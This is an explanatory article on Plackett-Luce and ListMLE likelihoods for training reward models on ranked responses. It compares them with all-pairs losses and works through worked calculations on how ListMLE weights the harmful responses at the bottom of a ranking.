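# Plackett-Luce likelihoods for reward models trained on ranked responses, and the effect of emphasising the bottom of the ranking on unsafe outputs

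## What are ranked responses, reward models and the Plackett-Luce model?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that scores the response. Developers use it in place of human judgement when they train language models such as chat assistants. People can read only a small part of what a language model produces during training, so they judge a sample, and the reward model learns from that sample to predict how they would judge the rest.

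Those judgements are usually comparisons. A judge may pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, or may rank K responses to one prompt from best (rank 1) to worst (rank K). Given a score for each response, the Plackett-Luce model assigns a probability to every possible ranking. It is named after R. Duncan Luce, who published the underlying axiom in 1959, and Robin Plackett, who derived the model in 1975. To train a reward model with it, developers adjust the network to make the judges' rankings as probable as possible.

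The Plackett-Luce formula builds a ranking from the top down, but harmful responses land near the bottom if the judges rank well. This is the reason to ask whether the choice of formula affects what a reward model learns about harm.

### Where a ranked list comes from

Most reward models are language models with a different last step. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes a design in which the developer joins the prompt and response into one sequence and runs a pre-trained language model over it. The developer then multiplies the final layer's vector at the last position by a set of learned weights to get a single number.

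The rankings can come from people. The usual reference is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons, which made collection faster. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so no set of scores can reproduce every judgement, and a model that treats a ranking as partly random makes more sense than a fixed rule.

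A language model can also rank the responses. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model the full text of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and asked it to select the response that best fit the document. They then removed that response and repeated the question with the rest until they had a complete ranking. For harmful requests, the judge ranked up to four responses: two from a public safety dataset, a rewrite of the more harmful of those two with less usable detail, and an outright refusal.

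The arithmetic below uses a simplified list of the same kind, with invented scores. Suppose a user asks how to get into an ex-partner's email account, and a judge ranks four responses.

| Rank | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: declines, then explains how to recover one's own account and where to find help with a hostile ex-partner | 3 |
| 2 | B: declines in one sentence | 2 |
| 3 | C: describes in general terms how people trick others out of passwords | 1 |
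| 4 | D: gives step-by-step instructions and a deceptive message ready to send | 0 |

A and B are acceptable. C and D are harmful, and D is clearly the worse of the two.

### How developers use the scores

The policy is the language model that the scores train or steer. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. InstructGPT was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting model.

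Best-of-n selection is simpler and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The policy generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Developers can also filter responses, keeping some as training data and discarding the rest. Gaebler and colleagues combined selection and filtering. For each prompt in a separate set, they kept the top-scoring response, and then they fine-tuned the policy on these responses.

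These uses depend on different properties of the score. Best-of-n works as long as the best response to a prompt scores highest. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. A filter with a fixed cut-off, such as one that discards every response scoring below zero, depends on the absolute level of the score, which a ranking contains no information about. Xiao and Zhu point out that developers train the reward model on comparisons but then apply it to each response by itself.

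Some of the evidence on ranking losses comes from experiments with no separate reward model at all. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the reinforcement-learning objective with its drift penalty. Write π for the policy, π_ref for the reference model it starts from, r for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. The policy that does best on this objective has a known form:

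$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term with Z(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when comparing two of them. The remaining term, β times the log of the probability ratio, is the implicit reward. It is positive if the policy gives the response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative if the probability is lower. Developers can therefore put the implicit reward into a preference loss and train the policy directly.

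Under direct preference optimisation, a loss that lowers the implicit reward of response D lowers the policy's probability of writing D in the same step. With a separate reward model, lowering D's score doesn't affect the policy until someone uses the reward model to train the policy or filter its outputs, and the policy may never write anything like D in the meantime. A result from one setting is therefore some evidence about the other, but it may not hold there.

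### The Bradley-Terry model for pairs

For two responses, the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the scores are s₁ and s₂, the probability that a judge prefers the first response is

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}=\sigma(s_1-s_2)$$

where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give 0.5. A gap of 1, as between A and B, gives 0.731, and the gap of 3 between A and D gives 0.953. Training consists of minimising the negative logarithm of this probability over the pairs that judges have decided. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding the same constant to both scores has no effect; this property, shift-invariance, holds for the Plackett-Luce model too.

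The Bradley-Terry loss can also be applied to a ranked list by splitting the list into pairs. Four ranked responses give six pairs, each with a winner. The InstructGPT developers averaged the loss over all the pairs from a prompt, which gives the all-pairs loss. The Plackett-Luce model instead treats the whole ranking as one event.

### The Plackett-Luce model for whole lists

The Plackett-Luce model starts from Luce's choice axiom, which states that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on which other items are available (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2019, *Modelling rankings in R*). If every item has some chance of being chosen, the axiom implies that each has a positive worth and that the probability of choosing it is its worth divided by the total worth of all available items. Reward models set the worth of a response to e raised to its score, so the choice probabilities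 are a softmax over the scores.

In the example, a judge who picks the best of all four responses picks A with probability 0.644 and B with probability 0.237. If the judge chooses only between A and B, the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269. The odds of A against B are 2.72 to 1 in both cases.

This is a strong assumption, and near-duplicates are the standard counterexample. Suppose a judge prefers response A to a one-sentence refusal, B, 73% of the time. If someone adds a second refusal that differs from B by one word, the judge would presumably still choose A 73% of the time. Under the axiom, however, A's probability drops to 57.6%, because the copy takes its share from A and B in proportion to their probabilities. This matters in practice for safety data, since pools of candidate responses often contain several similar refusals.

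To get from a single choice to a ranking, one repeats the choice. The judge picks the best response from the full list, sets it aside, picks the best of what is left, and continues until one response remains. Each pick is a stage. (This is, almost word for word, the procedure that Gaebler and colleagues gave their judge model.) If the scores in rank order are s₁, s₂, …, s_K, the probability of the whole ranking is the product of the stage probabilities:

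$$P(1\succ 2\succ\dots\succ K)=\prod_{i=1}^{K-1}\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{s_j}}$$

The denominator at stage i covers only the responses that the judge has not yet placed. The product sometimes runs to K, which makes no difference because the last response has no competitors and its factor is 1. With K = 2 there is a single stage, and the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. The model can also handle a judge who ranks only the top few responses. The product then ends after those responses, and the data contain nothing about the order of the rest.

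### Scores with noise

The same probabilities also arise without a sequence of choices. If a random number drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution is added to each response's score, and the responses are sorted by their totals, the resulting order follows the Plackett-Luce model exactly. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) restates this, which is Yellott's 1977 result.

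The Gumbel distribution has a skewed bell shape with a long tail on the high side. Its cumulative distribution function is exp(−exp(−g)), and its standard deviation is about 1.28. One can read the random number as the judge's error in perceiving a response's true quality. The judge then ranks the responses by their perceived quality. In the example, the standard deviation of this error is somewhat larger than the gap of 1 between neighbouring responses, which helps explain why B overtakes A 27% of the time.

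Under this interpretation, which economists call random utility, deleting C and D from the list doesn't change the noisy totals of A and B, so the chance that A ranks above B is 0.731 whatever other responses the judge sees. Every pair inside a Plackett-Luce ranking follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same scores. A score therefore means the same thing in both models, and a reward model can in principle learn the same scores from whole lists or from separate pairs.

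The direction of the skew also matters. Noise with its long tail on the low side would produce the worst-first, or reverse, Plackett-Luce model, in which a judge repeatedly eliminates the worst remaining response. This model generally gives the same ranking a different probability than the best-first model does.

### ListMLE

Training needs a quantity to minimise, and the natural one is the negative logarithm of the probability of the ranking that the judge gave:

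$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\left[\log\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{s_j}-s_i\right]$$

Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, introduced this loss for ranking documents in search engines and named the method ListMLE, for maximum likelihood estimation on lists. They showed that the loss is convex in the scores and that its computing time grows linearly with the length of the list. They also showed that the loss is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data, and under a condition on how the judges' rankings vary, minimising it leads to the ranking rule that is most often exactly right. In their experiments ListMLE outperformed two earlier listwise losses, ListNet and RankCosine.

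Xia and colleagues counted a predicted ranking as correct only if it matched the true order in every position, so swapping A with B was as bad as swapping A with D. This is an odd standard for safety purposes. They noted that in real applications the seriousness of a mistake may depend on where it falls in the ranking, and they left that case for later work.

The loss has the same form for language-model responses as for documents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) and Xiao and Zhu both present it as a way to train reward models on rankings, with the network's score for each response replacing a document's relevance score.

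The four responses to the email request have scores 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the judge ranked them in the order A, B, C, D. The calculation has three stages.

| Stage | Responses still unplaced | Choice | Probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | A | 0.644 | 0.440 |
| 2 | B, C, D | B | 0.665 | 0.408 |
| 3 | C, D | C | 0.731 | 0.313 |

The product of the three probabilities is 0.313, so judges who behaved as the model assumes would give this exact order about 31% of the time. The loss is the sum of the contributions, 1.161.

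Calculating the loss for other scores helps put that number in context. A reward model that gives all four responses the same score treats the 24 possible orders as equally likely, and its loss is log 24, or 3.178. A model that reverses the scores, giving 3 to the step-by-step instructions and 0 to the helpful refusal, has a loss of 7.161. Doubling the original scores to 6, 4, 2 and 0 keeps the same order but lowers the loss to 0.415. The loss can therefore keep falling after the order is correct, because wider gaps between the scores make the observed ranking more probable.

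## Does a full-ranking likelihood train a better reward model than pairs?

A developer can train a reward model on ranked lists with the all-pairs loss, which covers all K(K−1)/2 pairs in a list, or with the full Plackett-Luce likelihood. Both losses need one score per response, so they take about the same compute on the same lists. In theory the full likelihood makes better use of the data, but the advantage is small for short lists, and experiments have not reliably found it.

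### Breaking a ranking into pairs

The InstructGPT reward model, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. Shuffling the pairs from all prompts into one dataset made the model overfit in a single pass. In a ranking of nine responses, each one belongs to eight pairs, so one pass could update the network on the same text eight times. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training step stopped the overfitting. It also saved computing time, because the network scored each of the nine responses once instead of processing 36 pairs.

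The pairs in a ranking are not independent, and the overfitting is one symptom of this problem. If a judge ranks A above B and B above C, then A must also be above C. Four responses form six pairs, which could have 64 combinations of outcomes if they were independent. Only 24 of those correspond to a ranking, and the other 40 contain a cycle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

The all-pairs loss still treats the six comparisons as independent. For the email example, the product of the six pair probabilities is 0.289, while the Plackett-Luce probability of the ranking is 0.313. If all four scores are equal, the product is 1/64 and the Plackett-Luce probability is 1/24.

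This double counting doesn't by itself push the scores in the wrong direction. If the judges follow the Plackett-Luce model, each pair's average loss is still lowest when the gap between the two scores equals the true gap. But the all-pairs loss weights the evidence less than ideally, which makes the scores less precise.

### The efficiency result

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out what this costs. Their main analysis rests on two assumptions:

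- The true score is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response. Training only has to find the weights, as if a developer froze a language model and trained a new last layer.
- The judges' rankings really follow the Plackett-Luce model with those scores.

Under these assumptions both methods converge on the true weights, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n) for n rankings. The full likelihood is also asymptotically more efficient, which means that with enough rankings its estimates scatter less around the truth. Write θ* for the true weights. As n grows, the errors of the two estimates approach normal distributions:

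$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta_{\text{full}}-\theta^*)\to N(0,\;I^{-1})$$

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta_{\text{pairs}}-\theta^*)\to N(0,\;\Sigma^{-1}\,E[GG^{\top}]\,\Sigma^{-1})$$

Here, I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one ranking reveals about the weights. Σ is the average curvature of the all-pairs loss, and G is the gradient of that loss on one ranking. If the pairs were independent, E[GGᵀ] would equal Σ and the second variance would simplify to Σ⁻¹. The pairs are dependent, so E[GGᵀ] and Σ differ. By a general theorem of statistics, the second variance is at least as large as the first.

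Zhu and colleagues compared the full-ranking likelihood with the pairwise one on simulated rankings of four and nine items, using three random features and between 10 and 500 samples. The full likelihood had the smaller error as the number of samples grew, and its advantage was larger with nine items. Their finite-sample error bound for the full likelihood is worse by a factor of K², but they think this is probably because the proof is loose.

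The following calculation, which is not from their paper, measures the advantage in the simplest case, where all K responses have equal true scores and the model estimates a separate score for each. Let H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. A Plackett-Luce stage with m responses left contributes (m−1)/m units of information, which adds up to K − H_K over the whole ranking. This total spreads evenly over K−1 independent comparisons between scores, so the estimate of each comparison has variance (K−1)/(K−H_K), divided by n. For the all-pairs loss, the curvature is K/4 and the gradient has variance K(K+1)/12, so the variance of each estimate is 4(K+1)/(3K), again divided by n.

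| Responses per ranking | Variance, full likelihood | Variance, all-pairs | Extra rankings the all-pairs loss needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 4 | 1.57 | 1.67 | 6% |
| 7 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 12% |
| 9 | 1.30 | 1.48 | 14% |

The last column approaches 33% for very long lists. The percentages will change when the true scores differ, but in this case a developer with lists of four would gain about as much from collecting 6% more rankings as from switching to the full likelihood.

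Better estimates of the weights may also fail to improve the policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible responses in which a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response stays at least 0.1 below the best achievable reward on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. This happens because some responses are so rare in the data that their scores are unreliable. They propose penalising the scores of poorly covered responses. The problem arises for rankings as well as pairs, so changing the ranking loss does not remove it.

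### When the assumptions fail

Developers usually train the whole network, not only its last layer. The efficiency result applies when the number of weights is fixed and the number of rankings keeps growing, but a reward model may have billions of weights and learn from tens of thousands of rankings. Overfitting and the choice of when to stop training could then easily matter more than a 6% difference in efficiency.

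The assumption about the judges matters more for safety. If their rankings do not follow the Plackett-Luce model, the two losses can converge to different scores even with unlimited data. Consider a hypothetical example with three of the responses to the email request: A (the helpful refusal), B (the one-sentence refusal) and D (the step-by-step instructions). Suppose 80% of judges rank them A, B, D, while the other 20% reward compliance and rank them D, B, A.

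| Loss | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and D | Gap between A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.94 |
| Plackett-Luce | 0.85 | 1.55 | 2.40 |

Both losses keep the majority's order, but they place D at different distances below the refusals. Collecting more rankings from the same judges would not remove this difference. Neither distance is correct, because a single set of scores can't describe two groups with opposite tastes. The fitted Plackett-Luce model also misdescribes these judges, since it gives B a 28% chance of coming first when nobody ranks B first. Comparing the efficiency of the two methods means little here because they estimate different things.

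### Tests of separate reward models

In November 2023, Banghua Zhu, first author on the efficiency paper, released *Starling-RM-7B-alpha* with Frick and colleagues. This reward model is built on Llama 2 and was trained with the full Plackett-Luce likelihood on Nectar, a dataset in which GPT-4 ranked seven responses to each prompt. The team later released a larger version, *Starling-RM-34B*, and tested it on up to 1,000 prompts per benchmark.

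| Share of pairs in the right order | 7B model | 34B model |
|---|---|---|
| Human preference | 76.2% | 80.7% |
| Truthfulness | 68.4% | 71.2% |
| Safety | 76.7% | 78.2% |

The safety benchmark pairs a safe response with an unsafe one, so the larger model did not rank the safe response higher in about 22% of cases. These figures cannot show whether the loss helped, because the developers did not report results for a version trained on pairs. The developers also warn that the model probably inherits GPT-4's preferences, such as favouring longer responses.

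Robotics has produced more direct comparisons. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained reward models for a simulated robot arm on tasks such as pressing a button or closing a box. A program that knew the true reward compared short clips of the robot moving. The researchers built ranked lists by inserting each new clip at the right place, and then trained a policy on the learned reward.

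With 500 comparisons, breaking the lists into pairs gave a higher success rate than a listwise loss on five of eight tasks, and the average success rates were 74.8% for pairs and 67.0% for the listwise loss. With 1,000 comparisons, pairs did better on six tasks, and the averages were 82.9% and 70.1%.

At 500 comparisons, nearly all of the average difference comes from one task, pressing a button behind a wall, where pairs reached 79% and the listwise loss reached 18%. Without that task, the averages are 74.2% and 74.0%. At 1,000 comparisons, pairs still lead by about six points when the task is excluded.

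This is only indirect evidence about ListMLE, because Choi and colleagues used a different listwise loss. They gave the ranks evenly spaced target scores and trained the model to match each clip's probability of coming first, as in the earlier ListNet method. Their pairwise loss was also unusual, because it used the score itself as the worth instead of e raised to the score. With the usual exponential, the same method averaged only 45.9% with 500 comparisons, so the choice of worth function made a larger difference than the choice between pairs and lists.

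The experiment does support using ranked data, as distinct from listwise losses. With the same worth function and a budget of 500 comparisons, pairs taken from ranked lists averaged 74.8%, against 53.7% for pairs of clips drawn independently. A developer can get this benefit with a pairwise loss.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026), which appeared in August 2026, is a closer test of the question. The researchers had the model GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five pictures of a simulated robot by how close each was to completing a task. They trained one set of reward models on these rankings with the Plackett-Luce likelihood and another with the all-pairs loss. They ran every configuration with five random seeds, and each run collected four rankings per round for 182 rounds. The table gives the final success rate of the resulting policies, with Plackett-Luce first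 and all-pairs second.

| Task | Rankings of 3 | Rankings of 4 | Rankings of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 74% vs 83% | 86% vs 84% | 81% vs 89% |
| Close a door | 40% vs 44% | 48% vs 52% | 54% vs 47% |
| Press a button | 22% vs 36% | 41% vs 45% | 26% vs 7% |

The all-pairs loss has the higher average in six of the nine cells, and its overall mean is 54%, compared with 52% for Plackett-Luce. Katkuri and colleagues emphasise the bottom-right cell, where Plackett-Luce leads by 19 points with a p-value of 0.045, or 0.405 after correction for the number of comparisons. No other cell comes close to significance.

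This is weak evidence that the losses are equivalent. Standard errors in the table reach 22 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for either loss. The rankings also differed between runs, because each policy generated its own pictures. A small side experiment with three seeds suggests that the choice of pictures to rank can matter a great deal. On the drawer task, with one ranking of three pictures per round, Plackett-Luce models averaged 27% success when the researchers picked pictures at random and 93% when they picked pictures from different stages of the task.

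Katkuri and colleagues also summarise a 2025 analysis that fits this pattern. In it, Lee, Yi and Oh proved that longer rankings can improve sample efficiency under the Plackett-Luce model, but in their experiments a method that split the rankings into pairs performed better and needed less computation.

### Tests of policies trained directly on rankings

Other researchers have applied the ranking losses to a policy's implicit reward, so their results are less direct evidence about reward models.

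Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) made the cleanest comparison of this kind in *LiPO*. For each prompt, they sampled eight responses from a language model and compared them using a reward model. They trained policies on the same lists with several losses, including ListMLE and the all-pairs loss, and used a larger language model to judge how often each policy's output beat a reference answer. The last row uses lists of three responses that people ranked.

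| Data | Policy size (parameters) | ListMLE | All-pairs | Weighted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 770 million | 67.1% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 770 million | 43.3% | 44.8% | 47.9% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 11 billion | 82.0% | 82.4% | 83.8% |
| Helpful dialogue | 11 billion | 68.8% | 68.8% | 69.8% |
| OpenAssistant conversations | 770 million | 23.5% | 25.5% | 27.1% |

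ListMLE is level with the all-pairs loss or slightly behind it throughout. Most of the differences are well within the margins of error, which are about one percentage point either way in the first four rows. The two-point gap in the last row is about three prompts out of 155. Human raters who compared outputs from the three losses also showed little preference between ListMLE and all-pairs.

The weighted-pairs loss, LiPO-λ, did best in every row. It multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that depends on how different the two responses' quality labels are and on where the current model ranks them. Liu and colleagues argue that ListMLE does worse because it ignores the size of quality differences. A list with labels 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 produces the same loss as one with labels 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The all-pairs loss also ignores the size of these differences, so this cannot explain a difference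 between it and ListMLE. Their argument does suggest that developers may gain more by changing the weights on pairs than by replacing pairs with a full-ranking likelihood.

In *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (October 2025) tested shorter rankings by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on either the best response in a set or the best two in order, with feedback from a reward model. With the Plackett-Luce model, adding the second choice made little difference. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, was 48.1% with one choice and 47.7% with two. On Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark, it was 35.6% and 35.8%.

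Both versions beat ordinary direct preference optimisation on pairs, which had win rates of 40.2% and 32.6%. Longer answers may explain part of that lead. After AlpacaEval's correction for length, the scores were 41.3% for one choice, 40.1% for two and 41.2% for ordinary pairs.

A different probability model, Mallows-RMJ, did benefit from the second choice. It uses the order of the responses but not the size of the gaps between their scores. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 51.2% with one choice to 53.0% with two. Tang and Feng did not test full rankings because they expected longer rankings to add noise as well as information. Their experiments therefore provide no information about the order of responses near the bottom.

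### Average quality and harmful responses

Training on the full-ranking likelihood instead of all pairs seems to make little difference to the average quality of a reward model or policy. In theory, the full likelihood has a modest advantage if judges behave as the Plackett-Luce model assumes, but the experiments are too noisy, or too far from that assumption, to confirm it.

Average accuracy can hide the errors that matter for safety. If a reward model ranks the four email responses correctly except for swapping two neighbours, it orders five of the six pairs correctly, an accuracy of 83%, whichever neighbours it swaps. Swapping A and B ranks a curt refusal above a helpful one, while swapping B and C ranks a description of how people steal passwords above a refusal.

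None of the head-to-head comparisons can distinguish between these two errors. The robot tasks involve no harmful responses, Liu and colleagues used only the helpfulness portion of Anthropic's dialogue data, and the benchmarks in Tang and Feng's study measure general and technical ability. The Starling developers measured safety but did not compare their model with one trained on pairs.

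## Which end of the ranking does the Plackett-Luce loss push hardest?

ListMLE usually pushes harder on the bottom of the ranking than on the top, even though the Plackett-Luce formula starts with the choice of the best response. The best response takes part only in the first stage, while the worst takes part in every stage, and the loss pushes its score down each time. This push weakens once the worst response scores far below the others.

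The figures for the email example below are original calculations from the ListMLE formula, not experimental results.

### The gradient at each rank

The gradient of the loss with respect to a score is how fast the loss rises as that score rises. Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient, so a positive gradient means the loss pushes the score down.

Each stage adds one term to the loss: the log of the total worth of the responses still on the list, minus the score of the response that the judge chose. Raising the score of any response still on the list makes the first part grow, at a rate equal to that response's softmax share, which is the probability the model gives to choosing it at that stage. If the judge did choose it, the second part subtracts 1. Adding up the stages gives the gradient for the response at rank j:

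$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=\sum_{i=1}^{\min(j,\,K-1)}\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k=i}^{K}e^{s_k}}\;-\;\mathbf{1}[j<K]$$

The last term is 1 for ranks 1 to K−1 and 0 for rank K, because the judge never has to choose the last response. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for language-model responses, with the signs reversed because it maximises the log-likelihood.

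If an untrained reward model gives all four email responses the same score, the responses still on the list at each stage have equal shares.

| Response | Share at stage 1 | Share at stage 2 | Share at stage 3 | If chosen | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.250 | | | −1 | −0.750 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.333 | | −1 | −0.417 |
| C | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.500 | −1 | +0.083 |
| D | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.500 | | +1.083 |

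The push on D is 44% stronger than the push on A. The loss also pushes C down slightly, even though the judge chose C over D at stage 3, because the judge had passed over C twice before that. Yamashita and colleagues point out that the loss pushes a response down whenever its shares add up to more than 1. The gradients in a list always sum to zero, because the shares at each stage add up to 1. Here the upward push is split between A and B, while nearly all of the downward push falls on D.

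For K responses with equal scores, the gradient is −(1 − 1/K) at the top and 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K at the bottom. The top gradient stays below 1 in size, while the bottom one grows roughly with the logarithm of K. In a ranking of nine, the longest that InstructGPT's contractors produced, the gradients are −0.89 and +1.83. The loss pushes the first six responses up, though the sixth has a gradient of only −0.004, and pushes the last three down. The all-pairs loss pushes equally hard at both ends when the scores are equal.

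The difference in gradient size between the two ends shrinks as the model learns the order. When A to D have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, their gradients are −0.36, −0.10, +0.06 and +0.39.

These numbers are the push on each score, but one network produces all the scores. A weight change that lowers D's score will also move the scores of responses that resemble D, so the actual change in a score can differ from the push on it.

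### Waiting times

The gradients at equal scores match Savage scores, which statisticians use to test whether two groups differ. This match is a useful check on the derivation. SAS's *The NPAR1WAY Procedure*, a page of software documentation, gives the formula for Savage scores, which yields −0.75, −0.417, 0.083 and 1.083 for four observations.

Savage scores are expected waiting times minus 1. Suppose four runners finish a race at random times, each drawn independently from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. On average, the first finishes at time 0.25, the second at 0.583, the third at 1.083 and the last at 2.083. The gaps grow because fewer runners remain. If each response with score s gets an exponential waiting time with rate e^s, sorting the responses from shortest wait to longest reproduces the Plackett-Luce model exactly. The last finisher is usually a long way behind, so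 last place is stronger evidence of a low rate than first place is of a high one.

*Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (Nagpal, 2025) shows that the Plackett-Luce likelihood has the same form as the one in Cox's proportional hazards model, which medical researchers use to compare survival times. Turner and colleagues credit Allison and Christakis with using this equivalence in 1994. In a medical study, a patient who outlives everyone else was at risk each time another patient died, and surviving each time is some evidence that their own risk is low. Likewise, the judge in the email example could have picked D at three stages and passed it over each time.

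### What particular mistakes cost

Gradients describe how the loss responds to small changes in the scores. To see how ListMLE treats larger mistakes, suppose a reward model gives four responses the scores 3, 2, 1 and 0 but swaps the scores of two neighbouring responses.

| Responses with swapped scores | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.161 | |
| A and B | 1.923 | 0.76 |
| B and C | 1.975 | 0.81 |
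| C and D | 2.161 | 1.00 |

The same gap in scores costs more towards the bottom. Write s_j and s_{j+1} for the correct scores of the two neighbours, and R for the total worth of all the responses that rank below them. The swap then adds

$$\log\frac{e^{s_j}+R}{e^{s_{j+1}}+R}$$

to the loss. At the bottom of the list R is zero, so the increase equals the whole gap between the two scores. Higher up, the responses below the pair add the same amount to the top and bottom of the fraction, which brings it closer to 1. The all-pairs loss would add exactly 1.00 for each of the three swaps.

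The important swap for safety is between B and C. ListMLE penalises it only slightly more than a swap between two acceptable responses, and less than a swap between two harmful ones. Extra pressure at the bottom of a list is therefore different from extra pressure at the boundary between acceptable and harmful responses, and a ranking doesn't show where that boundary lies.

Two larger mistakes show the asymmetry more clearly. In the first, the reward model scores the worst response highest, so D gets 3, and A, B and C get 2, 1 and 0. In the second, it scores the best response lowest, so A gets 0, and B, C and D get 3, 2 and 1. Both mistakes put three of the six pairs in the wrong order. The table shows how much each stage adds to the loss, compared with the correct scores.

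| Mistake | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D scored highest | +1.00 | +1.76 | +2.74 | +5.50 |
| A scored lowest | +3.00 | 0 | 0 | +3.00 |

An over-scored bad response raises the loss at every stage. D should lose to A, then to B, then to C, but its share of the probability grows from 0.64 to 0.84 to 0.95 as A and B leave the list. An under-scored good response, in this case A, raises the loss only at stage 1. The judge's pick then removes A from the list, and the model has the other three in the right order. The all-pairs loss would add 6.00 in both cases.

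The push on the misplaced response is also larger in the first case, where the gradient for D is +2.44, than in the second, where the gradient for A is −0.97. In *Modelling time-varying rankings with autoregressive and score-driven dynamics*, Holý and Zouhar (2021) prove that, for a ranking of K responses, the upward push on any response is always less than 1, but the downward push on the last response can get arbitrarily close to K−1. For a ranking of nine, those limits are 1 and 8.

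The paper illustrates this with a tournament between three teams with strengths 2, 0 and −2. The teams finish in the expected order 76.3% of the time, and the result then barely changes the estimates, with no team's strength getting a push larger than 0.14. If the order is reversed, the favourite finishes last and gets a downward push of 1.75, while the weakest team finishes first and gets an upward push of 0.98.

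This asymmetry looks useful for safety. If a reward model gives a harmful response a high score and a judge ranks that response last, ListMLE corrects the score more strongly than it would correct the opposite error. But the correction is just as strong when a judge mistakenly ranks a good response last.

### Position-aware ListMLE

Search engine researchers have usually wanted the opposite emphasis, because people seldom look past the first few results and errors at the top of the list therefore matter most. In *Choice by Elimination via Deep Neural Networks*, Tran, Phung and Venkatesh (2018) complain that training a Plackett-Luce model puts effort into separating items far down the list.

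In 2014, *Position-Aware ListMLE*, by Lan, Zhu and colleagues, made a different criticism, arguing that ListMLE ignores position altogether. It starts with an example of five documents whose correct order is 1 to 5, and two scoring functions, f₁ and f₂, that each make a mistake. The table shows the worth (e raised to the score) of each document, with a row without mistakes added for comparison.

| Scoring function | Worth of documents 1 to 5 | Mistake | ListMLE loss |
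|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | None | 3.11 |
| f₁ | 4, 5, 3, 2, 1 | Swaps the first two | 3.21 |
| f₂ | 5, 4, 1, 2, 3 | Reverses the last three | 4.72 |

f₁ has the lower ListMLE loss. But NDCG, the usual measure of search quality, gives more weight to placing good documents near the top, and it scores f₂ higher, at 0.985 to 0.871 under the standard formula. Lan and colleagues took this contradiction as evidence that ListMLE does not capture the importance of position.

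The two mistakes differ greatly in size, though. The first function misorders one pair of documents with close scores, while the second misorders three pairs, including one in which document 5 has three times the worth of document 3. The all-pairs loss would also be lower for f₁. A fairer comparison uses five evenly spaced scores (4, 3, 2, 1 and 0) and makes the same mistake at each end. Reversing the top three adds 2.58 to the ListMLE loss, and reversing the bottom three adds 3.00. ListMLE therefore penalises the mistake at the bottom 16% more, whereas in the original example the second mistake adds about 17 times as much as the first.

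Lan and colleagues also made two theoretical arguments. One relies on Xia and colleagues' consistency proof for ListMLE, in which a ranking is simply right or wrong. But that proof doesn't determine how the loss weighs one mistake against another when the model cannot get everything right. Xia and colleagues had already noted that the increase in loss from swapping two items depends on their positions.

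The other argument uses the chain rule of probability, which lets us calculate a ranking's probability one position at a time in any order, including from the bottom up. Lan and colleagues concluded from this that every position must be equally important.

The chain rule holds for any order, but only the best-first order gives factors that are softmaxes over the scores. In the email example, the best-first model puts D last with probability 0.700. The reverse Plackett-Luce model, whose first step is a softmax over the negated scores, puts D last with probability 0.644. Factoring the same probability in a different order doesn't change the loss or its gradients, so it can't show which position gets the strongest push.

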